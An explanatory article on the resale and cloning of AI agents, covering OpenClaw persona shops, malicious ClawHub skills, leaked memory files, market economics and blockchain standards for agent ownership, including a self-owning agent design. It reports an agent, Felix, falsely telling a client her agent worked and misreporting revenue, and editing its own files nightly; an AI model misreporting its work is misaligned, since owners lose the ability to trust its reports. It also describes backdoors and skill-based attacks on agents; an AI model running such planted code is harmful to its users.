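# Secondary markets for trained AI models and agents: safety, ethics and regulation of the trade in copies

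## What is sold when a trained model or agent changes hands

In a secondary market for AI models, someone other than the original developer sells copies of a model, or of an agent built on one, usually after improving it. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a developer sets through training. Anyone who has the weights file can run and copy the model. An agent is a model combined with instructions, memory and tools so that it can carry out tasks over many steps. Most sellers start with a general-purpose base model made by a large company and add something of their own, such as further training, written procedures or months of accumulated notes. The trade is new and few people have written about it as a single subject, so much of the evidence on its risks comes from studies of models in general.

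In May 2026 a blogger bought the "Felix package" from the entrepreneur Nat Eliason. Felix is an agent that Eliason set up to run an online business, which sells, among other products, copies of Felix's documentation that buyers can use to make their own Felix. Felix runs on OpenClaw, which is free software. According to *OpenClaw is an AI beast* (2026), the buyer installed OpenClaw on a remote server, added the package and named the resulting agent Aeon. Eliason's revenue dashboard showed almost $200,000 in sales across all products in about two months.

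### The parts of the product

The blogger received text. In Bankless' podcast interview *Building a Million Dollar Zero Human Company with OpenClaw* (2026), Eliason confirmed that the goods in his shop are "just markdown files", or plain text with light formatting. He estimated that 1 to 2% of purchases led to angry complaints from buyers who had expected something more sophisticated. An agent also has other parts, and most of them are not transferred with the files.

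The base model stays with its developer. Felix ran on Claude Opus 4.6, a model to which the company Anthropic sells access, according to a parts list that the agent generated for the newsletter The Next New Thing. Eliason never held Claude's weights and could not sell them. Each buyer opens an account with Anthropic or connects some other model, and the agent's behaviour depends partly on that choice. It also depends on the text files and conventions in the agent's workspace, which Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a research group's introduction to the software, presents as the source of that behaviour. In Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* (2026), a researcher at that company, which hosts AI models, tried OpenClaw with two models. With Claude the agent took initiative, and with OpenAI's Codex it kept asking permission for trivial steps. This is one user's impression, but it suggests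 that a package tuned around one model may behave rather differently on another.

Some sellers do trade in weights. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, produces either a complete new file of weights or an adapter, a small file that changes the base model's behaviour when loaded with it. In a common type called LoRA, the seller leaves a weight matrix W of the base model unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A. The adapted model uses W + BA in place of W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. The adapter is useless without its base model. Felix's parts list includes neither fine-tuned weights nor an adapter.

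Eliason's buyers pay for an agent's instructions and memory. *Agent workspace*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, lists the files that hold them. AGENTS.md holds operating rules, SOUL.md the persona and its limits, USER.md the owner's preferences, and MEMORY.md long-term facts. The workspace also has a dated log for each day and a folder of "skills" with procedures for particular jobs. A seller need not hand over all of this. According to the upload instructions for Eliason's shop, Claw Mart, as reproduced by ClawKit, a persona consists of SOUL.md, MEMORY.md and supporting documents.

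An agent may also depend on tools and credentials. Felix had access to a payment processor, rented servers, an email service and separate coding agents. A text file can explain how to use these but does not contain the accounts. OpenClaw keeps passwords, model log-ins and session transcripts outside the workspace, and its documentation warns owners not to store secrets with the files they back up. The buyer therefore supplies new credentials, which give a stranger's instructions access to the buyer's email or money. The overview *OpenClaw* quotes the project's advice to treat third-party skills as untrusted code.

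### How an agent matures, and what a buyer can read

Eliason compares a fresh OpenClaw installation to a teenager just entering the workforce. The difference between that and Felix is what he can sell. A matured agent is one whose value comes from what it has gained since its starting point, whether through memory, edited instructions or fine-tuning.

An agent's memory builds up as it works. Yang (2026), in *Full Tutorial*, describes three layers of memory in Felix: a folder of durable facts about people and projects, a note for each day, and a file of the owner's habits and hard rules. A nightly job moves important information from the daily notes into the folder of facts. All of it is plain text, so a buyer can read it. But a working agent's memory is full of information about other people. The OpenClaw documentation tells owners to keep the workspace private, and a seller with paying clients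 has good reason to remove their details before selling. The memory's structure sells more easily than its contents. Yang shares Felix's memory set-up as a prompt of more than 6,500 characters, which readers paste into their own agents before adding their own memories.

Edits to an agent's instructions tend to follow a mistake. In early March 2026, Felix told a client three times that her agent was working when it was not. Eliason responded with a mandatory checklist that ends with sending a real command and confirming that a result comes back. By Felix's account in The Next New Thing, a similar job a few weeks later went smoothly. Eliason put the checklist in the memory file, so memory and instructions are not clearly separate. Felix also edits itself. A nightly job reviews the day's conversations, picks one thing to improve and changes a skill, a template or a core file. Eliason told Bankless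 that eight or nine in ten of these changes are good and that he sometimes reverses one in the morning.

A buyer can read the resulting rules, but usually not about the incidents that led to them. One exception is a rule Eliason wrote after Felix reported revenue wrongly three nights in a row, which includes the dates of the failures. OpenClaw recommends backing up the workspace with Git, a program that records each saved version, so a history of the edits may exist, but the buyer sees it only if the seller includes it. Even a readable file can go unread if it is too long, and Felix's memory file, by the agent's own description, ran to 60 pages of warnings.

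Someone who has both the base model and the fine-tuned version can subtract one set of weights from the other to see which numbers changed, but there is no reliable way to tell from the difference how the fine-tuned model will behave. The buyer has to test it, and ordinary tests can miss a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present.

### Four transactions

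"Selling an agent" can mean at least four things, and "secondary" means something slightly different in each.

A seller can hand over the only copy of an agent. This is the closest equivalent to selling a used car, since the agent stops working for one owner and starts working for another. Transferring an OpenClaw agent would resemble moving it to a new machine. The documentation describes that as copying the workspace, pointing the configuration at it, and copying the session database separately if the new machine needs it. These steps leave the original files in place, so the seller has to delete them afterwards. The buyer has to trust that the seller did so, because nothing in a file shows how many other copies exist.

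Eliason sells clones, meaning copies made while the original keeps running. The sale is secondary because Eliason is an intermediary between the developer of the base model and the buyer, and sells what he has added. Aeon itself is not second-hand, since the blogger was the first person to use it. The original and the clone diverge from the first day because Felix's nightly edits do not reach Aeon unless someone sends them. Some blockchain standards make cloning a function of the agent's ownership record.

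An agent can also be rented, in which case the customer need never hold its files. Eliason's business also builds agents to order for other companies. The customer pays a set-up fee and provides a messaging account and an access key for a model. Felix then builds and maintains the agent, in some cases on servers that Felix manages. A listing titled *Felix* on the site AmyBot is closer to a plain subscription. It offers an "AI CEO persona" for 2,000 credits a month and does not name Eliason or mention a licence from him. Rental is secondary only in the sense that it involves a middleman. If the agent runs on the supplier's machines, the supplier can still correct it or switch it off, which someone who has sold a file cannot do.

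Finally, a seller can transfer all their rights in a model or agent, including the right to make and sell further copies. The buyer then supplies the market. The nearest comparison is the sale of a music catalogue, after which people keep the records they already have and the buyer receives the income from new ones. Such a sale is secondary because it can cover only what the seller owned. Eliason could sell Felix's instructions, its name and the separate corporation that holds its earnings, but no rights in Claude. A fine-tuned model likewise remains subject to its base model's terms.

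### How copies differ from used goods

Someone who sells a copy of a trained model or agent still has the original, unlike someone who sells a used car, and can sell another copy to the buyer's competitor the next day. Copies are scarce only when a promise or contract limits them.

Another copy also costs almost nothing to make. The same was true of the business's first product, a PDF guide that grew from 29 pages to 66. Eliason said that sending each new version to every past buyer costs him next to nothing. The seller pays to mature the agent only once, but every buyer has to pay to run their copy. The Hugging Face researcher spent more than $400 on Claude in one week.

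Prior use can be a selling point for an agent, whereas it lowers the value of a car. The AmyBot listing, for example, advertises "5+ months of real production use."

The most important difference for safety is that nobody can recall a delivered file. A carmaker that finds a fault can recall the cars, which are countable and have registered owners. A seller who finds a dangerous rule in a package can write to the buyers and send a corrected version, but some will ignore the message and some will have edited the files too heavily for the correction to fit. Others may have passed copies to people the seller cannot identify.

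### When copies fail together

Copying also changes the pattern of failures. Suppose 1,000 firms each run a different agent, and each agent independently has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. On average 10 fail per day, and more than 20 fail on fewer than one day in 500. If the firms instead run identical copies that all receive the same input, there is a 1% chance that every copy fails that day, and otherwise none do. The average is still 10 failures per day, but the worst case to plan for rises from about two dozen to 1,000.

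Real cases fall somewhere in between. If n agents each fail with probability p, and the correlation between any two of their failures is ρ, the variance of the number of failures is

n p (1 − p) [1 + (n − 1) ρ].

With n = 1,000 and p = 0.01, the standard deviation is 3.1 under independence (ρ = 0), ten times that (31.6) at a correlation of only 0.1, and 99.5 when ρ is 1.

How much this matters depends on the kind of damage. If each failure spoils one firm's newsletter, the total expected harm is the same whether the agents fail together or separately. If the firms rely on one another as backups, or if all the agents place the same wrong order in one market, a joint failure does more harm than 1,000 separate ones. Clones in use are also less uniform than in the example, because model outputs are partly random, owners edit the files, and inputs differ. However, an attacker can give all the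 clones the same input.

The best measurements of shared errors compare different models rather than identical copies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Overlap was higher between models that shared a developer or architecture, and between more accurate models. The pair most relevant to trade in derivative models is two of Meta's Llama models, one that handles images and a related one that handles only text. They gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong, which is consistent with the image model being a derivative of the text model.

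These raw figures somewhat overstate the dependence, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how tempting the wrong answers were, and counted only agreement beyond that level, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. They also measured how alike two models' open-ended answers were by compressing them together, since shared patterns make the joint file smaller. The most similar pairs scored 0.167 for shared failure and the least similar 0.086. The excess agreement is therefore smaller after the correction but still present, and it is greater among models that write alike. They argue for comparing agents as whole configurations, with their instructions, memory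 and tools, but they tested bare models. Whether a buyer's edits to a Felix would make it fail at different moments from other copies remains untested.

Buying models from several sellers and following the majority answer gives less protection than it seems to, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%. Confidence doesn't help much either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes an exploratory test on only 46 science questions, in which GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared some of their confident errors.

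When buyers' models make the same errors, the people harmed may not be buyers themselves. Kim and colleagues simulated hiring by up to 20 firms with the same job description, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently and at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews (0.75 to the 20th power). When each firm picked a language model at random, around 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so not every shared rejection is a mistake. If all the firms used the same model and got the same ranking from it, 75% of applicants would get no interviews, however many firms they applied to.

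## Online shops for ready-made agents

Eliason's shop, Claw Mart, is one of several that sold ready-made set-ups for OpenClaw in 2026. Most of what is known about these shops comes from the sellers, whose pages give prices and claims but don't show how well the products work. Security researchers have examined ClawHub, OpenClaw's free registry of skills, much more closely and found hundreds of malicious packages there.

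### What the shops sell

Claw Mart began because new OpenClaw owners kept telling Eliason that they did not know what to do with the program. He told Bankless that free skills were easy to find, but that sellers who earn money from their work usually make better products. Sellers pay $20 a month and 10% of each sale. Operation Talon's *How to Sell AI Agent Skills on ClawMart (Step by Step)* gives typical prices of $49 to $99 for a persona and $19 to $39 for a skill. The buyer pays once and downloads configuration files, prompts and a set-up guide, according to AIToolly's directory entry *Claw Mart* (2026), which repeats the shop's claim that every listing comes from a real working set-up. Operation Talon, which sells there, describes no check of that claim. It listed four products in under five minutes, and says a product goes on sale as soon as the seller uploads the file.

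Zac Frulloni, a software engineer, created the online shop Remote OpenClaw. In May 2026, its *AI workflow marketplace for OpenClaw and Hermes Agent* listed 18 products, all the shop's own. The shop charges $49 to $79 for a persona and $119 to $199 for a bundle, and gives some skills away. It offers outside sellers 90% of the price and promises to test their submissions by hand for security. It tells buyers to use Claude Sonnet 4 or a better model because cheaper ones make the personas unreliable.

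ClawAgora advertises "a mature agent trained by experts". Since it sells workspace packages, "trained" presumably means that someone has edited and tested text files, not changed a model's weights. In April 2026, PeerPush's *ClawAgora* (2026) described a market for workspace templates. By October, TrustMRR's *ClawAgora* listed monthly plans from $29.90 to $239 for an agent that sorts email and prepares morning briefings. According to CSS Light, outside sellers can also offer agents on ClawAgora, and the shop has no connection with the OpenClaw project. TrustMRR's profile mentions neither a commission nor a security check.

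The cheapest goods are the setup files in AI Agent Store's *Claw Starter Kit*. Most kits contain one to six files, and they cost from nothing to $29.50. The store calls them "community-tested" and handles the payments, but mentions no commission or security check. Some listings have little to do with agents, such as one under content creation that advertises homemade crispy rice. A seller listed as "Marco (AI agent)" charges $9 for a kit that checks other agents' instructions for misleading lines.

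Independent sales figures are scarce. TrustMRR reads revenue directly from a company's account with the payment processor Stripe. On October 20, 2026, it showed that ClawAgora had taken $394 since it opened, about the price of 13 months on the cheapest plan. ClawAgora had no active subscriptions then, and TrustMRR still showed none two weeks later.

Claw Mart's figures are self-reported. Around late March, Felix told The Next New Thing that the shop had made $19,512 from running the marketplace, while Felix had earned $80,991 as a seller in it. If the $19,512 were all commission at 10%, sales through the shop would total about $195,000. The true figure must be much lower, because the $19,512 also includes sellers' subscriptions and, as Eliason told Bankless, substantial income from building custom agents. OpenClaw Report, an anonymous commentary, says that TrustMRR verified Felix's revenue,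 but that total does not show what other sellers earned. The commentary also argues that Felix's customers are mostly AI enthusiasts who saw Eliason's posts and wanted an agent like his. If so, Claw Mart's success is stronger evidence of demand for Felix than of demand for agents from strangers.

### Malicious skills in ClawHub

In early February 2026 the security company Koi Security examined 2,857 skills on ClawHub and judged 341 of them malicious (The Hacker News, 2026). Of those, 335 had plausible names, such as youtube-summarize-pro, and told users to install another program first. That program was Atomic Stealer, which steals data from Apple computers. Koi called the campaign ClawHavoc.

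A malicious skill can do a lot of damage because OpenClaw does not isolate skills from the rest of the agent. According to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, an installed skill can act through any account the agent is already logged in to. Lakera, another security company, notes that phone apps, unlike skills, have to ask for each kind of access. Lakera linked 44 skills to ClawHavoc and counted at least 12,559 downloads of them. The number of victims is unknown because some people may have downloaded a skill without installing the fake prerequisite.

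Other teams ran their own audits. *ClawdPwned*, an academic paper, checked skills against a standard list of security risks for language models. Snyk (2026) covered a second registry as well as ClawHub. Oathe, which makes a skill scanner, took a random sample and compared its verdicts with those of a rival scanner, Clawdex. eSecurity Planet's *Over 41% of Popular OpenClaw Skills Found to Contain Security Vulnerabilities* describes an audit by the company ClawSecure.

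| Audit | Skills examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security, in The Hacker News | 2,857 | Malicious | 341 (11.9%) |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | Likely malicious | 49 (1.9%) |
| Oathe | 1,620 | Dangerous or malicious | 88 (5.4%) |
| Clawdex, on the sample from Oathe | 1,620 | Malicious | 7 (0.4%) |
| ClawSecure, in eSecurity Planet | Over 2,890 | Signs of the ClawHavoc campaign | 18.7% |
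| Snyk | 3,984 | At least one critical flaw | 13% |

These results differ partly because the teams counted different things. A critical flaw can be an honest mistake, so Snyk's 13% is not an estimate of how many skills are malicious. The teams also drew different samples from a registry that was growing quickly. Most of the teams sell security products and have some interest in finding problems. Still, the risk grows with each skill a user installs. Someone who picked 20 skills at random would have about a one in three chance of getting at least one malicious skill at *ClawdPwned*'s rate, and more than a nine in ten chance at Koi's. Real users don't pick at random, and a well-known skill is probably safer than these figures suggest.

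The number of malicious skills on ClawHub had risen to 824 by the time the registry passed 10,700 skills, according to the *ClawHub Malicious Skills Report* from OpenClaw Launchpad, an unofficial site. According to the same report, ClawHub began scanning skills with VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, and OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, added a way for users to report a skill. ClawHub also shows scan warnings on its listings.

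These audits covered free registries, not the paid shops. But the shops sell the same kinds of files, and a buyer's agent runs them with the same powers, so the ClawHavoc trick would work there too. Claw Mart's $20 monthly fee would do little to deter someone who expects to steal passwords.

### Personal data in memory files

A seller can also harm people by accident. OpenClaw keeps an agent's memory on the owner's machine. FitzGerald (2026) counts this as an advantage in *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated*, because owners can switch to another company's model without starting over. But the owner can also copy the memory for a buyer without anyone else checking what is in it.

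Other people's information can get into the files when Felix reviews its conversations each night. A lesson it saves from an exchange with a customer can easily include the customer's name or problem. When The Next New Thing asked for an example of a mistake, Felix named two clients and described one client's business, her complaints and the faults in her agent's set-up, including an access key saved in the wrong file.

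If an owner sells such an agent with its MEMORY.md included, the buyer's agent treats the file as its own memory and sends the contents to the buyer's chosen model. The agent may then mention one of the seller's clients in an email to a stranger. If the seller once pasted a password into a chat and the agent wrote it down, the buyer gets the password too.

Text that agents read sometimes contains credentials. Snyk found that 283 of 3,984 skills (7.1%) exposed access keys, tokens or passwords, according to Digital Applied's *OpenClaw ClawHub Security* (2026). This figure covers skills, not the memories of sold agents, so it does not show how often a sale leaks credentials. ClawSecure also found skills that collected the contents of agents' memories, which suggests that memory files are worth stealing.

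Sellers can clean the files before a sale, but access keys are much easier to find than private information about clients. Keys often follow a fixed pattern (Claw Mart's begin with "cm_live_"), so a simple search will catch many of them, but no search pattern will find every sentence about a client's illness or unpaid bill. If the seller includes the Git history, it will still contain lines deleted from the current files. The owner can cancel a leaked key, but nobody can make a client's leaked details private again, whatever duties data protection law places on the seller.

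Writing a new memory file for the buyer that contains only general lessons would be safer. This takes more work and loses some of the detail that made the original useful. A seller who skips the work can charge the same price, and the buyer will probably not notice the difference.

### Why careful makers may leave the market

Eliason argued for paid shops on the grounds that money encourages people to make better products. That works only if buyers can recognise a better product. In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof showed what can happen when they cannot, with used cars as his main example. The owner of a car knows whether it is a bad one, a "lemon", but the buyer does not. Good and bad cars therefore sell for the same price, which reflects the average quality. Owners of good cars can't get what their cars are worth, so they keep them. The average quality falls,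 buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars keep theirs too.

Akerlof gave a simple case in which trade stops completely. Suppose that the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly between $0 and $2,000, and that every car is worth one and a half times as much to a buyer as to its owner. At a price p within that range, the only owners who sell are those whose cars are worth less than p to them. The average car on sale is then worth p/2 to its owner and

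1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p

to a buyer. Buyers will not pay p for something worth 0.75p to them, and this holds at every price in the range. (Above $2,000 all the cars are on sale, but the average one is worth only $1,500 to a buyer.) No car changes hands, although every one of them would be worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

The argument is slightly different for copies. A low price keeps good cars off the market because an owner who sells has to give up the car. The maker of a finished agent gives up almost nothing by selling a copy, so a low price instead affects the earlier decision of how much care to take in building it.

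In an invented example, a careful maker spends $5,000 building and testing an agent, and a careless one spends $200. A sound agent is worth $100 to a buyer and a bad one is worth nothing. If half the agents on sale are sound and buyers cannot tell which, they will pay at most $50. At that price, a maker who sells 80 copies takes in $4,000. The careless maker earns a $3,800 profit, while the careful one loses $1,000 and leaves the market. If buyers can tell the agents apart, the careful maker sells 80 copies at $100 each and earns a $3,000 profit, and the careless one sells nothing.

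More generally, if a share q of the agents is sound, careful makers cover their costs only when

80 × $100 × q ≥ $5,000,

which means that q must be at least 62.5%. Below that level careful makers leave, which lowers q further. Higher sales would help them, since 100 copies at $50 would cover the $5,000. But as long as both makers get the same price and sell the same number of copies, the careless one always ends up $4,800 better off.

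The example understates the harm from bad agents because it assumes that they merely fail to work. If each one also did $50 of damage, the average value to a buyer would fall to $25, and the careful maker would earn only $2,000 in sales. Thieves are also less sensitive to price than careless makers. Someone who publishes a skill that steals passwords can give it away, so low prices will not drive that person out.

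Most of the files are plain text, so buyers could avoid part of the problem by reading them before paying. They could spot a suspicious command in a sales agent's instructions, though they couldn't easily judge whether the agent would win any customers. But a buyer who has read the files no longer needs to buy them, a difficulty that Kenneth Arrow, another economist, described in 1962 for information in general.

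The limited evidence about the shops fits Akerlof's account. At Claw Mart, the best-known seller earned far more than the shop made from running the marketplace, and Remote OpenClaw had no outside sellers in May. This could be because buyers trust a few names and ignore everyone else, but it could also be because the shops are new and compete with free skills.

### Reviews, audits, warranties and liability

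Phrases such as "battle-tested" do not help buyers much, because a careless maker can use them too. A useful signal has to be harder for the maker of a bad agent to produce. Akerlof mentioned guarantees and brand names. Felix is in effect a brand, but an unknown maker needs some other way to show quality.

Reviews are easy to collect, but they reveal only the faults that users notice, and few buyers will ever find out that an agent has been secretly copying their files. Even visible faults can be missed. If a bad agent visibly fails for one buyer in ten, the chance that five reviewers are all satisfied is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%. AI Agent Store displays a rating of 5 out of 5, from five ratings, for its own starter-kit marketplace. It also offers a "credibility widget" that sellers can put on their pages to show buyers what it calls a "third-party profile", although in this case the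 store is rating its own marketplace. Some projects record reviews on a blockchain, which makes them harder to alter later but does not help reviewers notice more faults.

Audits can catch problems that users miss, but auditors disagree. Oathe rated 88 skills dangerous or malicious, while Clawdex flagged only 7 in the same sample. Oathe has an interest in that comparison, although it published one confirmed false alarm and three flaws in its own method. ClawHub marks Eliason's *ClawMart Creator*, a skill for uploading products to Claw Mart, as suspicious, but ClawKit labels it "Official Verified". The warning may well be a false alarm, because the skill's job is to use a secret key and send files to an outside server, and a skill built to steal data would do much the same.

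The worked example gives a rough idea of how good an audit has to be. Suppose there are equal numbers of careful and careless makers, and the audit passes every sound agent but also lets through a fraction f of the bad ones. The share of sound agents on sale is then 1/(1 + f), and a maker whose agent passes earns $8,000/(1 + f). That covers the careful maker's costs if f is no more than 0.6, so an audit that catches 40% of bad agents is enough to keep careful makers in the market. For care to be more profitable than carelessness, the audit must catch more than 75%. If Oathe's verdicts are right, Clawdex caught at most 8%. At that rate the careful maker would earn less than $4,200 and still leave the market. These scanners also look for security problems, not competence, so an agent could pass every scan and still be useless at its job.

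Warranties work differently, because the maker bears the cost of a bad product. If both makers in the example promise refunds and every disappointed buyer claims one, the careless maker has to return all the money. The careful maker returns nothing and can charge the full $100. But buyers can keep the files after a refund, and the careful maker starts to lose money once more than 37.5% of satisfied buyers claim one. In April 2026, Remote OpenClaw's *OpenClaw Marketplace* offered a "100% satisfaction guarantee". By May the shop had replaced it with case-by-case refunds for problems such as duplicate charges and failed delivery. It gave no reason for the change. Buyers are no longer promised a refund if a persona works poorly.

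Who decides on complaints also matters. Claw Mart's support agent, Iris, handles emails from customers who say that another seller's product is no good. If Iris cannot resolve a case, it goes first to Felix, which sells its own products in the same shop, and then to Eliason.

A refund covers only the price of the package, which may be a small part of the loss if a thief gets into the buyer's accounts. Making the shop liable for the damage would give it a reason to check products before selling them. At a commission of 10%, the shop in the example earns $400 from 80 sales at $50, so it has little reason to spend $1,000 on a thorough review. If the shop were liable and a bad agent did $50 of damage to each of the 80 buyers, an unchecked product with an even chance of being bad would cost the shop $2,000 on average. The shop would then have to check the product, charge more or refuse to sell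 it.

This depends on the shop having enough money, and ClawAgora, with $394 in total revenue, could not compensate even eight of those buyers. Buyers would also have to show that the package caused the damage, which is hard when they have edited the files and chosen the model themselves. Product liability law might ease that burden. ClawHub gives skills away and earns no commission that could pay for reviews or compensation. If it were liable for every malicious skill, its operators might reasonably decide to close it.

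## Blockchain standards for selling, cloning and self-owning agents

A buyer at Claw Mart gets a folder of text and cannot find out who else has a copy. Three proposals for Ethereum, a public blockchain, would give each agent an ownership record that anyone can look up. A token is an entry in the blockchain's shared ledger that shows which account owns a particular item. A smart contract is a program on the ledger that changes these entries under fixed rules, for example when a buyer pays.

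Each proposal is an ERC, or Ethereum Request for Comments, a numbered draft that anyone may write and developers may adopt or ignore. The drafts differ on who can sell an agent. ERC-7857 treats the agent as its owner's property. Under ERC-8170, the agent has its own key and must sign its own sale. ERC-8181 makes the agent its own owner, so nobody else can sell it.

### ERC-7857: the agent as property

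An ordinary NFT, or non-fungible token, usually points to a file that everyone can see, such as a picture. An agent's model, memory and character are valuable partly because other people cannot see them, and a buyer who received only the token would not get the agent itself. *ERC-7857* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes transferring the token and the encrypted files together. In December 2025 the draft was at the "Review" stage, two stages before final.

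The files themselves stay off the blockchain. The ledger holds only a hash of each encrypted file, which is a short code that changes if the file does. A sale uses a function called iTransfer and works as follows:

1. A program called the prover decrypts the seller's file with the old key and encrypts it again with a new one.
2. The prover locks the new key with the buyer's public key, so that only the buyer can open it.
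3. The buyer, or an assistant whom the buyer has appointed, signs a statement that the new encrypted file is available in storage.
4. The smart contract checks the proofs, replaces the old hash with the new one, makes the buyer the owner and publishes the locked key.

Another function, iClone, runs the same checks but creates a second token for the buyer and leaves the seller's token unchanged. In the draft's example code, the buyer owns the new token and can clone it again. The code has no cap on copies and no royalty, so if a seller sells ten clones and each buyer sells ten more, there are 110 clones and the first seller has been paid for only ten. Wu and colleagues justify using NFTs partly on the grounds that each agent is unique, which is hard to reconcile with a function that duplicates agents.

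Rental uses authorizeUsage, which adds the customer's account to a list of accounts that may use the agent without seeing its files. A separate component, which Wu and colleagues call the "sealed executor", has to check the customer's signature, load the secret files, run the agent and return only the answer. They describe it as crucial but place it outside the scope of the standard. They suggest that it could be secure hardware, a form of encryption that allows calculations on encrypted data, or a trusted party. Renting through a trusted company would be the same as an ordinary subscription, except that the customer would log in with a blockchain account.

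The proofs can come from two technologies. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. A zero-knowledge proof is mathematical evidence that someone did a calculation correctly, and it does not reveal the data. As of August 26, 2026, the example code on Ethereum's standards site supported only trusted execution environments. The branch for zero-knowledge proofs contained a note to add support later and rejected every proof. This is a safe default, but developers who want to use zero-knowledge proofs have to write the verifier themselves.

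The draft acknowledges that with zero-knowledge proofs, the seller knows the new key because the seller has to create it. Unless the buyer encrypts the data again at the next update, the seller can read whatever the update adds. If the agent handles the buyer's email, this could include private correspondence.

Two other features of the example code could surprise a buyer. A sale does not clear the list of authorised users, so the seller's customers can go on using the agent until the new owner removes them. The code also includes a plain transferFrom function, which changes the owner without requiring any proofs. A buyer who receives the token that way gets no new key and may be unable to open the files. Developers can fix both, since the code is only an example.

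### What the proofs leave open

Neither kind of proof shows that the seller deleted anything. A seller who has read the files can keep a copy, and no calculation by the buyer would reveal it. Secure hardware could rule this out only if the readable files had never left it, and the draft does not require that. The example code also lets a seller register a second token for the same files, because it does not check for duplicates. A buyer who pays for an agent's only copy still relies on the seller's promise that no others exist, as with a folder of text.

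The proofs establish that the buyer received the same data that the seller had registered. They do not show that the agent is safe either, so an agent with instructions to steal passwords would pass. Encryption also removes a safeguard that buyers of plain-text files have, because neither the buyer nor a shop's scanner can read encrypted files before the sale unless the seller decrypts them.

An auditor could inspect the files and approve a particular hash. Each proof links the old hash to the new one, so the approval could carry over to later sales and clones. The draft doesn't include this audit, but a marketplace could add it. The example code includes a pause switch on the verifier, which lets whoever controls it block iTransfer and iClone for every agent that uses that verifier. A court could order that person to use the switch. The pause would not affect plain transfers or agents already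 running.

### ERC-8170: the agent signs too

*ERC-8170*, by a developer with the username nftprof, objects that ERC-7857 gives the agent no part in its own sale. Under ERC-8170, each agent has its own Ethereum account and encrypts its own data, and both the owner and the agent must sign any transfer or cloning. The reason is mostly practical. An agent that is about to move should save its data and prepare for the change so that it can orient itself afterwards.

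The author expects people to sell agents mainly as clones, and argues that nobody can fully sell an agent because its creator still knows how it works, as an architect does after selling a blueprint. Under ERC-8170, a clone gets its own account and starts without its parent's certificates, but the ledger records which agent it came from. The author mistakenly presents cloning as something ERC-7857 lacks, though that standard's iClone function does it. The two standards differ instead in the agent's signature and in the clone starting without its parent's certificates.

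*What Does It Mean to Sell an AI Agent?* (Antoine, 2026), a post on the software company Ethernal's blog, claims that an ERC-8170 buyer always receives an offspring, never the original. The ERC-8170 author's thread contradicts this by listing a transfer function for sales, which gives the same agent a new owner. Antoine's own explanation of the encryption also describes a token passing from Alice to Bob.

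Records of descent would help with recalls. If someone finds a dangerous rule in an agent, the ledger shows every registered clone and the account that now owns it. ERC-7857's log of clones would allow the same search. But an account doesn't give the owner's name or address, and the ledger has no record of anyone who copied the files without registering a clone.

Whoever operates the agent's computer can often get its key or tell the agent to sign, so the signature may show only that someone with access to the key approved the sale. (A later section discusses whether an agent could ever give or refuse consent in a moral sense.) If the agent refuses to sign or loses its key, the sale cannot go ahead, and the thread describes no procedure for either case. The author also asks whether to add a "passive mode" in which the owner signs for simpler agents, which would remove the main difference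 from ERC-7857 for those agents.

The encryption may have a more serious problem. A contract calculates the key to an agent's memory, and Antoine gives the formula as a hash of the contract, the token's number, the current owner and a counter that goes up with each sale. All four are public, so if the formula contains nothing else, anyone can work out the key, whatever the contract does to restrict access. The old owner's key no longer matches after a sale, but the change cannot erase memories that the old owner has already read.

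### ERC-8181: the agent owns itself

Some Ethereum accounts belong to a token, so whoever owns the token controls the account. *ERC-8181* (Cyan and Ruderman, 2026) puts the token inside its own account. The token and the account then own each other, and no outsider can move either. Special keys called executors let the agent act from inside secure hardware. Kieran Cyan, the first author, appears to be an AI agent, because the proposal's discussion thread describes a test in which an agent named Kieran recorded the state of its memory on the blockchain with no human involved in the decision.

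The proposal is more about authorship and accountability than trade. Cyan and Ruderman want an agent to be able to sign a scientific paper, and readers to be able to check which agent wrote it and what state its memory was in at the time. They argue that an agent's identity consists of its accumulated memories, relationships and work, and that the token only anchors them. A change of owner threatens accountability because the new owner could rewrite the agent's memory and keep its name.

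The proposal acknowledges several limits. It recommends secure hardware but does not require it, and it labels an agent without it "trust-dependent" because a human sponsor could take over the agent. A dead man's switch gives control to a nominated account if the agent goes silent for too long. This protects the agent if its server fails, but a nominee who can keep the server offline can also trigger the switch. The proposal also mentions a "brainwashing problem", presumably the danger that someone alters the memory of an agent that still formally owns itself. A hash on the blockchain can show that a memory has changed, but not whether the change was an improvement or an attack.

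Self-ownership does not completely prevent a sale. Antoine points out that someone with the right permission can replace the executors, which puts a new party in control without moving the token. The ledger would show the change of executors but no sale. Someone with access to the agent's files could also copy them and run the copy without a token.

It is also unclear who pays when a self-owning agent causes harm. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes two ways to hold agents accountable. Every agent could have a registered person or company that answers for it, or an agent could become a legal person with assets that a court can seize. An ERC-8181 agent's account could hold assets, but a court would need some way to take them from an account whose keys are locked inside secure hardware.

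There has been little outside criticism of ERC-8181 on Ethereum's discussion forum. One early reply approved of the proposal's name.

### What happens to an agent's reputation

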